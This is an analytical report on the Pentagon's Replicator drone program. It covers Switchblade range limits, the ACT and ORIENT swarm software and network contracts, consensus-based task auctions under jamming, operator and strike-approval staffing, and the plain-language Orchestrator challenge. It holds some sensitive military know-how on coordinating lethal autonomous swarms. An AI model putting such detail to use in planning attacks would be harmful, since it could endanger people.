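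The deadline strongly favored systems that were ready in the first round. Doug Bush, the Army's head of acquisition, said the Army was the biggest participant by quantity (Albon, 2024, *First round of Replicator to heavily feature Army systems, Bush says*). On the same panel, Slife said the Air Force had several promising programs, but that they were less mature than the Army's. In June 2024, General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the Army planned to buy more than a thousand Switchblade 600s over the next year (Defense Daily, *Army Plans To Field More Than 1,000 Switchblade 600 Attack Drones*). At $170,000 each, a thousand would cost $170 million, about a third of Replicator's first-year funding.

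The drawback of buying finished products is that each comes with its own controls. AeroVironment's tablet can also control the smaller Switchblade 300, but AeroVironment makes that munition too. The department officially named six companies across the two tranches, not counting boat builders. These companies had designed their products to sell separately to different customers.

The Army's 2026 request pairs 98 control units with 294 munitions, or one for every three. At that ratio, a thousand Switchblades need about 330 control units, with someone holding each tablet while its munition is in the air. If a C-100 spots a tank, the soldier watching its video has to pass the location to a soldier with a Switchblade, who has to find the tank again on a different screen. This process works for one tank but becomes very slow for fifty targets and a hundred munitions, and it gives the munitions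 no way to reassign targets among themselves after losses.

The department chose to add a layer of software over the companies' separate products rather than ask every company to rebuild its product around common controls, which the deadline hardly allowed. It called this layer "integrated enablers" and said the software could coordinate hundreds or thousands of vehicles. DIU awarded contracts for it to seven companies in November 2024, according to Aviation Today.

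Simpler connections can do some of the same work. The Switchblade 400, a lighter model that AeroVironment unveiled in autumn 2025, can connect to ATAK, a map application that soldiers use to share locations. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Army chose this model for LASSO, the program that had received Replicator's money for the Switchblade 600. A common map saves soldiers from reading coordinates to each other, but someone still has to assign each target. The quick change of model fits officials' stated aim of using each design for a short time and then replacing it.

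### Whether they can reach far enough

The objection that these machines suit Ukraine better than the Pacific is strongest for the Switchblade 600, the only weapon named in the first tranche. The Army's range requirement for LASSO was only 20 km. Officials wrote it for an infantry brigade that needs to destroy tanks on and around the ground it holds. A weapon could therefore pass Replicator's requirements check without having the range for the Pacific.

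The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. From a beach in Taiwan, a Switchblade could hit landing craft over the last 40 to 60 km of their crossing, although its maker designed it to destroy armoured vehicles. It could not reach the fight from Okinawa or Guam, so it would be useful only if troops and munitions were already on the island or a ship or aircraft could carry them close. The Army seems to have planned to store munitions in the region in advance, since it said LASSO would help expand its Indo-Pacific stocks. Moving them there in time is harder than supplying Ukraine, where munitions can arrive by road.

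The Army's scout aircraft have the same limitation. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, defended them by citing the war in Ukraine rather than the Pacific. He said the war had shown the value of small attritable drones, and that American soldiers would learn by using them.

Of the systems made public, the boats best answer the objection. A boat with the range DIU asked for could leave Okinawa, reach the waters around Taiwan and wait there for days. But Breaking Defense (2024) reports that DIU wanted companies able to build at least ten a month, or about 120 a year. At that rate, even several builders would have supplied only a few hundred boats by the deadline, so most of the promised thousands had to be small aircraft with much shorter ranges. The classified long-range weapons in tranche 1.2 could change this assessment, but their ranges and quantities are secret.

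Officials answered the objection mainly with an endorsement. When the department announced the first tranche, Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor as commander in the Indo-Pacific, called it "a critical step in delivering the capabilities we need". His view matters because he would have to fight with these systems and knew the classified part of the list. But his endorsement, made in a press release, covered the whole tranche and is not evidence that the Switchblade in particular has enough range.

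The DoD Office of Inspector General could examine the question properly in the review that its *Project Announcement* (2024) set out in July 2024. The office began the review without a request from Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG moves to assess high-stakes Replicator initiative*. A Pentagon spokesman promised full cooperation.

The review had already ended when the Congressional Research Service described it as under way. The DoD Office of Inspector General issued its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) on 2 September 2025, days after Replicator's deadline. The report is classified, and the office has released no redacted version.

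The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) states that the review made one recommendation, and does not list it among those still awaiting a decision from the department at the end of September. The number of recommendations does not show how serious the findings were. The final report covers only tranche 1.1, which included the Switchblade and the first boats. It does not cover the Altius-600, the Enterprise Test Vehicle and the long-range weapons that the department added in the second round.

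## The software and networks meant to make them work together

DIU bought the shared software and the network links it depended on through two projects. Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT) was meant to divide work among hundreds or thousands of vehicles. Opportunistic, Resilient and Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT) was meant to keep those vehicles in contact with one another and with their operators. DIU published both requests for proposals at the start of July 2024, gave companies until 19 July to respond, and announced the winners on 20 November, about nine months before Replicator's deadline.

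Officials had planned for this software since at least February 2024, when Captain Alex Campbell, head of DIU's naval portfolio, told a conference that senior leaders wanted the second tranche to cover it. Campbell expected the connected platforms to "do things that, frankly, we’ve never seen on the battlefield before" (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon’s Replicator effort will focus on software next*).

### What DIU asked for

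DIU wanted the ACT software to work "particularly when navigation and communications are disrupted or denied", according to a notice from the National Security Innovation Network (2024), one of DIU's program offices. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Solicits Tech Proposals for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming* (2026) lists the required functions. The software had to manage and prioritize missions, manage communications, and combine everything the vehicles' sensors detected into a single track for each target. The operator's screen had to handle hundreds of vehicles.

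Combining the tracks is difficult. Suppose a boat's radar and an aircraft's camera detect the same ship, but jamming has disrupted satellite navigation and the aircraft's estimate of its own position is off by 500 metres. Its report of the ship's position will be off by about as much. Software that treats the two reports as separate ships will send drones to both positions, one of which is empty sea. Software that merges reports too readily will count two ships sailing close together as one.

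DIU wrote the ORIENT request around the needs of the Navy's Pacific Fleet. *DIU seeks unmanned solutions to solve swarming network challenges at sea* (DiNardo, 2024) describes the aim as connecting hundreds or even thousands of autonomous weapon systems across great distances. Defense Daily reports that DIU wanted mesh networking, in which each vehicle can pass on messages for the others, and preferred systems that let vehicles join and leave the network automatically. It also wanted long- and short-range links, resistance to jamming, equipment in several sizes to suit different vehicles, and no proprietary interfaces.

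Cooper (2026), in *DIU Issues Commercial Solutions Opening for UxV Networking Tools*, adds that the network had to be able to broadcast new commands one way. A drone that only receives does not reveal its position by transmitting, but it also cannot confirm to the operator that the command arrived.

DIU received 165 proposals from 132 companies for ACT and 130 proposals from 119 companies for ORIENT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*. C4ISRNet's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) gives a total of 251 companies, which is the sum of the two figures and so double-counts any company that entered both competitions. All seven contracts were for prototypes, and DIU did not disclose their value or timetable, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts*.

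### What each company was to supply

| Company | Project | Product | Intended role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | ACT | Lattice for Mission Autonomy | Form teams from different makers' vehicles and give each team a task |
| L3Harris | ACT | AMORPHOUS (almost certainly) | Operator's interface, collaborative autonomy, systems integration |
| Swarm Aero | ACT | Not public | Not public |
| Viasat | ORIENT | MUSIC, a version of its NetAgility software | Mesh network that can use several kinds of link |
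| Aalyria | ORIENT | Spacetime | Join long-distance links to local mesh networks |
| Higher Ground | ORIENT | Not public | Not public |
| IoT/AI | ORIENT | Not public | Not public |

With Lattice for Mission Autonomy, an operator could combine the sensors, controls, payloads and weapons of several vehicles and give the team one job. Examples in Anduril's announcement, reprinted by ASDNews as *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems*, include searching an area, intercepting a target, relaying signals and arriving at the same moment.

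To make vehicles arrive together, the software has to allow for their different speeds. A boat at 35 knots needs about 37 minutes to cover 40 km, while a Switchblade 600 munition needs about 21, so a soldier has to launch the munition 16 minutes after the boat sets off. If waves slow the boat, the software has to delay the launch or keep the munition circling.

Anduril cited earlier exercises as evidence that Lattice works. In one, with the Pacific Fleet, the company connected Lattice to more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds. In another, a single soldier managed several aircraft that found and destroyed an anti-aircraft missile site. Both involved far fewer vehicles than the thousands DIU had in mind. Anduril also wrote that it had integrated Lattice with hundreds of assets, but they were spread over hundreds of locations, which is a different problem from making hundreds of vehicles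 work as one team.

L3Harris, a large defence contractor, says DIU chose it to provide a user interface, develop collaborative autonomy and act as systems integrator, the company responsible for making the separate parts work together. In February 2025 it launched AMORPHOUS and said it was building prototypes with it under contracts from DIU and the Army (L3Harris, 2025). Shephard's *L3Harris launches Amorphous software for control of uncrewed platforms* also names DIU as a customer.

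Jon Rambeau, an L3Harris division president, gave the clearest public description of how any of the ACT products would coordinate vehicles. He told Munoz, in *L3Harris' AMORPHOUS software targets drone swarm C2 capability*, that an operator would send a command to the swarm, and the vehicles would then communicate to determine how to carry it out together. If one dropped out, the others would detect the loss and work out how to fill the gap. L3Harris' sales sheet *AMORPHOUS* (2024) adds that one user could hand control of the vehicles to another.

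According to Munoz (2025), in *Navy League 2025*, Rambeau said the current phase of the contract ran until August 2025. By then he expected to have a basic working version and proof that it could control "north of 100" vehicles, and he hoped the services would begin to field it on a limited basis. L3Harris was therefore planning to show, at about the time of Replicator's deadline, that it could control roughly a twentieth of the program's minimum of two thousand vehicles.

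The start-up Swarm Aero builds both aircraft and software. Its job advertisement *Mission Development Lead* describes an aircraft designed specifically for swarming, and software for commanding thousands of machines of different kinds. The advertisement does not mention ACT.

DIU has not explained how the three companies' work was supposed to fit together. L3Harris's role as integrator suggests that DIU meant to combine it. But Anduril and L3Harris both offered to coordinate mixed teams of drones, so DIU may have been paying for competing versions of the same thing.

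The best-documented ORIENT product is Viasat's MUSIC, which uses software-defined networking. A program chooses the route for each message instead of leaving it to fixed settings in each radio. If jamming blocks a boat's satellite link, the program can send the message by short-range radio to another vehicle with a working link. Viasat (2024) says that MUSIC also lets vehicles from different makers share information and commands. Its team had used MUSIC to connect uncrewed maritime vehicles during an exercise in Australia in October 2024, a month before the award.

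Aalyria's Spacetime manages networks whose parts keep moving. According to Aalyria (2024), it controls steerable antennas and laser links, whose narrow beams must stay pointed at the receiver. A narrow beam is harder for an enemy to detect or jam from the side, but easier to lose when a boat rolls or an aircraft turns.

DIU's award announcement did not describe Higher Ground's or IoT/AI's ORIENT product. Higher Ground's earlier work suggests what it could offer. A record of a small-business award on Inknowvation describes an accessory that connects a mobile phone directly to a satellite, and a plan for a drone-borne hotspot that would serve about 20 square miles below it. Either may not have been its ORIENT product.

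### Why the network needed two kinds of link

DIU wanted ORIENT to connect long-distance links to local mesh networks because each does something the other cannot. A satellite can carry an order across the Pacific, but a message relayed through one in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, takes about a quarter of a second to arrive. That delay is fine for an order, but it would slow down drones that may have to exchange hundreds of rounds of messages to agree on a plan.

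Local radio is quicker but has a short reach at sea, because the curve of the earth blocks the signal. Two boats with antennas 3 metres above the water lose radio contact at about 14 km. An aircraft at 300 metres can reach a boat nearly 80 km away, so it can relay messages between boats that can't reach each other directly.

An aircraft relaying messages may not be free to search for ships. The software that assigns tasks therefore needs data on where the network has gaps, and the network depends on that software to send vehicles to fill them. This is probably part of what DIU meant by "communications management" in the ACT request.

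### One task, from the operator to the autopilot

Systems of this kind usually work in layers. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an earlier architecture for letting one person direct more than 150 vehicles. A person turns the mission's objectives into group manoeuvres, and software breaks those down into simple actions for each robot. According to the paper, nobody had deployed large swarms outside simulation at that time.

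The detailed design for Replicator is not public, but DIU's requests imply roughly the following layers. Suppose an operator wants to identify an unknown ship near a group of boats and scout aircraft:

1. **The operator's interface.** The operator marks the ship on a map, asks for a picture within 30 minutes and tells the vehicles to keep clear of some fishing boats nearby. The software turns this into a task with a location, a deadline, a priority and a forbidden area.
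2. **The network.** A satellite link carries the task to one boat, which passes it to the other vehicles by local radio.
3. **Task sharing.** Software on each vehicle with a suitable camera and enough fuel calculates how well that vehicle could do the job. The vehicles compare results and settle on one aircraft.
4. **Onboard mission software.** The chosen aircraft's computer plans a route around the forbidden area, chooses an angle for the picture and checks that enough fuel will remain for the return.
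5. **The autopilot.** This adjusts the motors many times a second to hold the course, and reports the aircraft's position and speed to the mission software.

The picture then travels back through the network to the operator. If another vehicle has also detected the ship, the ACT software has to merge the two reports.

The vehicle makers already supplied the autopilots and often some mission software. ACT was to add task sharing and the common interface, and ORIENT was to add the network. If the network fails after the third step, the aircraft can still take the picture because its route and autopilot are on board. But it cannot deliver the picture until it regains a link, and it cannot hand the job to another vehicle if something goes wrong.

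### An auction without an auctioneer

The companies have not published the algorithms that assign tasks. A well-known public method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, described in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009), but there is no public evidence that Replicator used it.

The algorithm works like an auction in which the bidders keep the records themselves. For each task, a drone's computer stores the highest bid received so far and the name of the bidder. A bid is a score for how well a drone could do the task. It might be the importance of the target multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of getting there. The drones repeat two steps:

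1. Each drone picks the task that adds most to its own score, as long as its bid beats the highest one it has on record. It goes on adding tasks until its list, or "bundle", is full. It sends no messages while it does this.
2. Each drone exchanges records with its neighbours. If two drones have claimed the same task, the higher bid wins and the loser drops it. The loser also drops any tasks it added later, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would do the lost task too.

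The process ends when the records stop changing. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), which applies the method to satellites, explains that the lists often overlap at first because the machines make them without communicating. The messages in the second step remove the overlaps.

Take the smallest useful case, with two drones, two targets and one target per drone. The scores are:

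| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 6 |
| Drone B | 8 | 3 |

Both drones first choose target 1. When they compare bids, A's 9 beats B's 8, so B drops target 1 and takes target 2. The total is 9 + 3 = 12.

The best assignment puts A on target 2 and B on target 1, for a total of 6 + 8 = 14. The auction doesn't find it because neither step makes the highest bidder give up a target. If A and B swapped targets, A's score would fall by 3, but B's would rise by 5.

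With two drones and one target each, the auction always yields at least half the best possible total, as long as no score is negative. Its total includes the highest score in the table, and the best possible total is the sum of just two scores, neither higher than that one. Twelve out of 14 is well above half, but some cases come close to the limit. If A's scores were 10 and 9 and B's were 9 and 0, the auction would yield 10 and the best assignment 18. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) mentions another decentralised method that guarantees about 63 percent of the best total for certain kinds of score.

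A central computer with all four scores would find the better assignment at once. When each drone takes only one target, standard methods can do this quickly even for thousands of drones. However, it is hard to get every score to the computer and every order back while an enemy is jamming the radios. The enemy could also stop all planning by destroying the computer. A decentralised auction produces a somewhat worse plan but does not depend on a central computer.

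### What happens when the link fails

If jamming cuts the link before drones A and B can compare bids, neither receives a higher bid for target 1, so both go there. Nothing attacks target 2, and the total score falls from 12 to 9 if a target counts only once, at the better drone's score.

The drones ran the same task-sharing software in both cases, so the difference of 3 came from the link. This is why ACT needed ORIENT. The example slightly overstates the waste, since a second attacker is useful if the defender shoots down the first.

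A commander who assigned the targets correctly before launch would have got the full 14 without any radio. Sharing tasks in flight is worth the trouble when something changes after launch, for example if a drone is lost or a new target appears.

Losses create a further problem, because a destroyed drone and a jammed one are both silent. Suppose A and B have finished the auction and B is flying towards target 2 when A stops transmitting. B can carry on or switch to target 1:

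| | A is still flying | A is lost |
|---|---|---|
| B carries on to target 2 | 12 | 3 |
| B switches to target 1 | 9 | 8 |

Switching gains 5 if A is lost and forfeits 3 if it is not. If p is the probability that A is lost, B should switch when 5p is greater than 3(1 − p), or when p is above 3/8. Rambeau describes the other drones in AMORPHOUS as recognising that one has dropped out, but does not address this uncertainty. A second route to A, through a satellite or another drone, would often show whether A is lost, and ORIENT was meant to provide such routes.

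Jamming weakens a link more often than it cuts it. The original algorithm is simplest to run when all the drones exchange messages in regular rounds, which is hard over a poor link. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extended a version that lets messages arrive at different times. Even that version can fail, and *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) cites studies in which lost messages and larger teams left some tasks assigned to two robots and others to none.

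The damage from lost messages also depends on how far ahead the robots plan. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) compared teams with perfect links to teams that lost some of their messages. With the asynchronous version of the algorithm, the losses raised the team's total effort by about 20 percent when each robot could claim one task at a time and by about 65 percent when it could claim twelve. Longer task lists probably do worse because they contain more claims that other robots haven't received.

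The best limit on each robot's task list was twelve when links were perfect, but two when messages were lost. A team that kept the limit of twelve after its links deteriorated did about 14 percent worse in total effort than one that changed to two, and its most heavily loaded robot did 30 percent worse. The result doesn't hold for every algorithm, since one of the three compared still did best with long lists. But it suggests that engineers who tune the software on a test range with reliable links may choose the wrong settings for war.

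Large teams can also overload their own network. If every drone sent its records directly to every other, 10 drones would send 90 sets of records in each round and 1,000 drones would send 999,000. Drones can avoid this by exchanging records only with their neighbours, but a record then takes several rounds to reach the whole group.

The auction can cause a serious delay. The highest bid has to reach every drone before the next-highest is certain to be final, so in the worst case the number of rounds is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of hops across the network. For 50 targets and five hops, that is 250 rounds. At a tenth of a second per round, the auction takes 25 seconds. If jamming stretches each round to two seconds, it takes more than eight minutes, enough time for a Switchblade 600 to fly almost 16 km. Most auctions would finish sooner, but a munition with eight minutes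 of search time left could run out of time before the auction ended.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the number of messages drones send. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which drones transmit when something changes instead of continuously. In simulations, this cut the number of messages by up to 52 percent without changing the quality of the plans. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes another method, which divides a swarm into geographical clusters so that fewer drones have to agree with one another.

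The one-way broadcasts in the ORIENT request offer a simpler fallback. An operator who has all four scores from the earlier example can use a single broadcast to send A to target 2 and B to target 1, for a total score of 14, without either drone transmitting. But the operator would not learn whether A had received the order or was still flying.

### Many makers and many interfaces

Each of Replicator's products came with its own controls, so A and B may not be able to understand each other's messages, although the examples so far assume they can. Even a simple command such as "come back" has no common meaning. A C-100 can fly back to the soldier who launched it and a boat can return to port, but a Switchblade 600 can only break off its attack and circle until its battery runs out.

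Bids raise the same problem. A's bid of 9 beats B's bid of 8 only if both numbers measure the same thing, and they don't if one company's software scores the chance of success while another's scores remaining fuel. The shared software can avoid this by calculating every bid itself, but then it needs accurate data on how far, how fast and how reliably each vehicle travels. A company may not want to give that data to a competitor.

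Some of the drone makers also competed in software. AeroVironment sells its own swarm-control software, and Anduril was supplying both Lattice and several of Replicator's aircraft. DIU was therefore asking some companies to open their products to a rival's software.

The usual solution is an adapter, a piece of software that translates between a vehicle and the program controlling it. If seven types of vehicle must each work with three control programs, engineers must write and maintain 21 adapters. With one agreed interface they need only ten, one for each vehicle and one for each program. But a common interface tends to include only the functions most vehicles share. If it leaves out the Switchblade's wave-off function, for example, an operator using the shared screen cannot call off an attack.

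Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director, said that because DIU was buying the software separately from the vehicles, it needed "open architectures, government-owned architectures" so that it could keep upgrading the software and fitting it to all kinds of hardware. She added that some vehicles might also need hardware fixes, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*. For instance, a small munition may have no room for a second radio, and routing software cannot help a vehicle with only one link. Kumar also said DIU's short timetable for testing all this was a challenge.

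### Whether one company should supply the platform

One way to reduce the integration work is to choose a single company's platform and make every vehicle connect to it. Anduril proposed something close to this when it offered a "common mission autonomy software baseline" for its own and other companies' vehicles, and said that Lattice would help establish the baseline for all the armed forces.

There is a good practical case for using a single platform. Every vehicle's bids come from the same method, testers have one system to check instead of several, and one company is responsible when two vehicles fail to work together. The time saved would have mattered a great deal because the program had nine months left.

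The main objection is dependence on one supplier. Once hundreds of vehicles and their operators rely on one company's software, replacing it means writing new adapters, repeating the tests and retraining people, so the company can charge more for upgrades. A single flaw could also affect every vehicle at once. If the supplier makes drones too, as Anduril does, it has a reason to make its own products work best with the software. There is no public evidence that Anduril did this, but rival makers would have to consider the risk before sharing their data.

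Anduril and L3Harris answer that their architectures are open, so other companies can connect to them. This meets only part of the objection, because a company can publish its interface but still own it, and can later change it or the terms for using it. Kumar calls for a "government-owned" interface, which would let the department replace the software behind it without asking every vehicle maker to start again. The department would have to secure that ownership in its contracts, but Haley and colleagues found that it was short of people skilled at negotiating them.

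The number of suppliers probably matters less than who owns the interface. Relying on one supplier for a few years is a tolerable risk if the department owns it. Otherwise, even hiring three may produce three groups of vehicles that cannot work together. DIU avoided committing to a single supplier by choosing three companies for ACT, but it has not published the contracts, so it is unclear whether it got the ownership Kumar wanted.

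DIU was still looking for a common platform after Replicator's deadline had passed. In January 2026, it joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had absorbed Replicator, in offering $100 million in a competition for an "orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's instructions into actions by the machines. The software had to be "vehicle-agnostic", or able to work with any vehicle, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Defense One (2026) described commanding groups of drones from different makers as harder than buying them in bulk. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Seeks Proposals for Autonomous Drone Swarm Initiative*, the Pentagon also requested swarms of different kinds of vehicles that could work together over limited or degraded links. DIU had made a similar request in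 July 2024.

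## The command model: a few people directing many machines

DIU never published an account of how commanders would use the ACT software, but its request to companies, the winners' descriptions of their products and officials' remarks give a fairly clear outline. An operator sets a mission, an area and some limits, and the software chooses a vehicle for each task. A person remains responsible for any use of force, but the public record does not show whether that person had to approve each attack.

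### What the operator would do

DIU wanted screens that allowed extensive planning before a mission and then let the operator work with live data from the vehicles and their sensors, according to ExecutiveGov.

Suppose a commander has 100 loitering munitions and wants to stop landing craft from reaching a beach. The operator marks off a patch of sea, orders attacks on landing craft there between 4 and 6 a.m., forbids any attack in a lane that ferries use, and keeps 20 in reserve. The software assigns the other 80 and reassigns them as the enemy shoots some down. The operator watches a map and can shrink the area, release the reserve or call off attacks.

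A person could make the decision to use force at any of several points. The operator could make it before launch, by setting limits and letting the software attack whatever fits them. The software could also wait for the operator's approval before attacking each landing craft, or announce each attack and proceed unless the operator objects.

Nothing published about ACT shows which of these DIU had in mind. Anduril's announcement, reprinted by ASDNews, lists strikes among the missions an operator can give a team, but does not say who approves them. Its account of the exercise in which a single soldier's aircraft destroyed a missile site also does not say who approved the strike.

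On the day DIU announced the ACT winners, Admiral Paparo, who would have commanded these drones in a war with China, said he would want a unit's defences on "full auto" if ballistic missiles were approaching it, Defense One reported. But he would carry out a complex attack on an enemy "very circumspectly, because you're taking lives". Most of the weapons publicly named for Replicator 1 are for attack, so his caution applies to them. However, he was speaking at a public event, and his remarks do not bind other commanders.

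### Three ways to share the work

People and software can divide the work in three main ways:

| | One operator per vehicle | Approval of each engagement | Direction of the group within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the vehicle's movements | Its operator, helped by an autopilot | Software | Software |
| Who chooses the target | Its operator | Software proposes, a person approves | Software, within limits a person has set |
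| People needed to control 100 munitions in an attack | 100 | A few | One or two |
| If the radio link fails before a munition has a target | No attack | No attack | The attack may go ahead |

Military writers often describe a person who must approve each attack as "in the loop" and one who supervises and can step in as "on the loop". The terms are useful but imprecise, and officials seldom define them.

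Each drone whose controls are publicly known had its own operator. The soldier who taps the target for a Switchblade 600 also approves the engagement, and someone has to watch the video from each Ghost-X or C-100. How the military controlled the classified systems is unknown.

ACT assumed that an operator would direct the group within limits, at least for moving and assigning tasks. Attacks could still require separate approval. The software could send 80 munitions to the right places, and a person could then decide whether to attack each landing craft. That combination fits Paparo's remarks best, but there is no public evidence that DIU required it.

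### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers who study how people control robots use a simple formula for the number of robots one person can look after, which they call the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can do useful work without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to check on it and give it new instructions. The "+ 1" counts the drone the person is dealing with at that moment.

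The times in this example are illustrative because nobody has published measurements for Replicator's drones. If a drone can work alone for 600 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can handle 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21 drones. While the first drone works alone, the person spends 30 seconds on each of the other 20, then returns to the first. A force of 1,000 drones would need 48 people (1,000 ÷ 21, rounded up).

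If someone has to watch a drone's video constantly, its neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one. An autopilot alone therefore does little to reduce the number of operators needed, because it takes over the steering but a soldier searching the video for a tank still cannot look away.

The formula also suggests that if DIU meant one person to control hundreds of vehicles from a screen, that person would have to direct them in groups. With the same neglect time of 600 seconds, someone handling 200 drones separately could give each only about three seconds of attention, which is hardly enough to find it on the map. Several operators might instead have shared the screen.

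If the same 1,000 drones fly in 20 groups of 50, and the software can run a group for 600 seconds before it needs 60 seconds of attention, one person can handle 11 groups and two people can direct the whole force. But those 60 seconds now cover 50 drones, or 1.2 seconds each, and most of the reduction in operators comes from giving each drone less attention.

Approving strikes is a separate job. If each approval takes 20 seconds, 100 strikes take 2,000 seconds to approve. One approver has 600 seconds in ten minutes, so approving them all in that time needs 3.3 people, or four in practice. In the example with 48 operators, who are already busy almost every second, the four approvers would have to be extra people, but that is still a small addition.

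Many more approvers may be needed if the strikes come close together. The calculation spreads them evenly over the ten minutes, but Anduril offers simultaneous arrival as one of the missions for a team, and commanders like it because a defender cannot shoot at everything at once. If 100 munitions arrive together, each of the four approvers has 25 strikes to consider, and at 20 seconds each the last approvals come after 500 seconds. A Switchblade 600 that has flown 60 km has about 490 seconds of its advertised endurance left, so at least the last four approvals come too late. Approving all 100 within a minute takes 34 people.

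### What the formula leaves out

An operator who switches to a different drone must first work out what it is doing. If that adds 15 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out falls from 21 to 14, and 1,000 drones need 72 people instead of 48. Drones also need help at irregular intervals. An operator with 21 of them has no spare time, so if two need help at once, one has to wait.

Trouble is also more likely in combat, when jamming and losses disrupt the plan. If neglect time falls from 600 seconds to 120, one person can handle five drones and the force needs 200 people. A headquarters that staffs for the average would be short of operators during the fighting. Keeping 48 people at their screens around the clock also takes 144 people in eight-hour shifts, plus cover for illness and leave.

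The formula covers only control, but launching the drones also takes people. If a soldier needs close to ten minutes to set up and fire each Switchblade 600, launching 100 in ten minutes takes about 100 soldiers, however few people can direct the drones afterwards. Soldiers could reduce that number by preparing some of the launch tubes in advance.

DIU recognised this problem in a later request for containers that could store and launch many drones. It said that soldiers often have to launch, recover and refit each aircraft by hand, and that this one-to-one approach "does not scale". UAS Vision relayed the request in *Defense Innovation Unit Wants Containerised Autonomous Drone Delivery Systems*.

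In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed staffing among the open issues for Congress, asking how many people the military might need to operate thousands of uncrewed systems and how this would affect the number available for other work. It also raised operator training and whether the services would have to reorganise, and mentioned proposals for specialised drone branches. It gave no estimate of the number of people needed, and the Pentagon has not published one. With the illustrative figures above, controlling 1,000 drones could take anything from two people to 1,000, depending mostly on which arrangement the military chose, so nobody can give a useful estimate until it says which.

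### Orders in plain language

One way to raise the fan-out is to shorten interaction time, for instance by letting commanders tell the machines what they want in ordinary words. This was the idea behind the Orchestrator prize, worth up to $100 million, which DIU, DAWG and the Navy opened on 13 January 2026. Companies had until 25 January to apply, and the government expected to make several awards.

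According to the Defense Innovation Unit, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of DAWG, wanted people to command machines "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" rather than by clicking through menus or programming behaviour. No other official statement comes as close to describing how a person would direct a group of machines within limits. Donovan also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. He did not mention whether the human must also approve an attack.

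The software had to accept orders by voice, text or touch. It also had to combine data and coordinate the whole fleet in real time, according to NextGen Defense. DIU planned a series of short development rounds, each harder than the last. A company that failed a round would drop out, and no company could join after the first round began. Companies that succeeded could go straight on to further contracts.

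The software can introduce a new kind of mistake when it translates an order into instructions for the drones. Given the order "Watch this channel until dawn, and tell me about anything heading east at more than 15 knots," it has to specify an area, a finishing time, a direction and a speed, and instruct the drones to report ships but leave them alone. If it takes "until dawn" to mean "by dawn", the drones may arrive as the watch should be ending. "Stop anything heading east" is worse, because "stop" could mean hail, block or sink. The software can guard against such mistakes by showing the operator its version of the order before sending it, but checking it takes up some of the time saved.

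DIU did not publish a list of entrants. The names come from news reports, largely from people who spoke anonymously:

- **SpaceX and xAI** competed together, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).
- **OpenAI** worked with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that its technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, with no part in running the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. One of the two companies was Applied Intuition, according to The Decoder.
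- **Google** was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February, after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) describes.
- **Anthropic** submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

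Several defence officials wanted the same limit that OpenAI set. According to The Decoder, they told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands but not control how the drones behave. This would reduce the damage if a language model behaved unpredictably in flight, but not if it misunderstood the order.

The Pentagon had not named a winner by 19 November 2026, when it announced that the program had advanced and that it would publish the results after the challenge was complete. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the aim was for one operator to direct a mixed fleet. The announcement did not include the size of that fleet or the number of vehicles anyone had controlled during the challenge.

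### "On the loop 100 percent of the time"

At a Senate hearing on 5 March 2026, Senator Jack Reed asked about command and control, warning that large numbers of autonomous systems increased the chance of miscalculation. Travis Metz, a Pentagon official, replied that operators were "on the loop on this 100 percent of the time" and that the department's lawyers were involved at every step. Reed had left him 28 seconds to answer, and Metz said the topic needed 28 hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

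Metz managed Drone Dominance, a separate program that was spending $1.1 billion on small attack drones, so the claim is not evidence about Replicator. DAWG worked closely with Drone Dominance, but that program's drones were quite different from a coordinated swarm. Most were first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. In trials that had ended days earlier at Fort Benning in Georgia, military operators sent them against targets about 10 km away.

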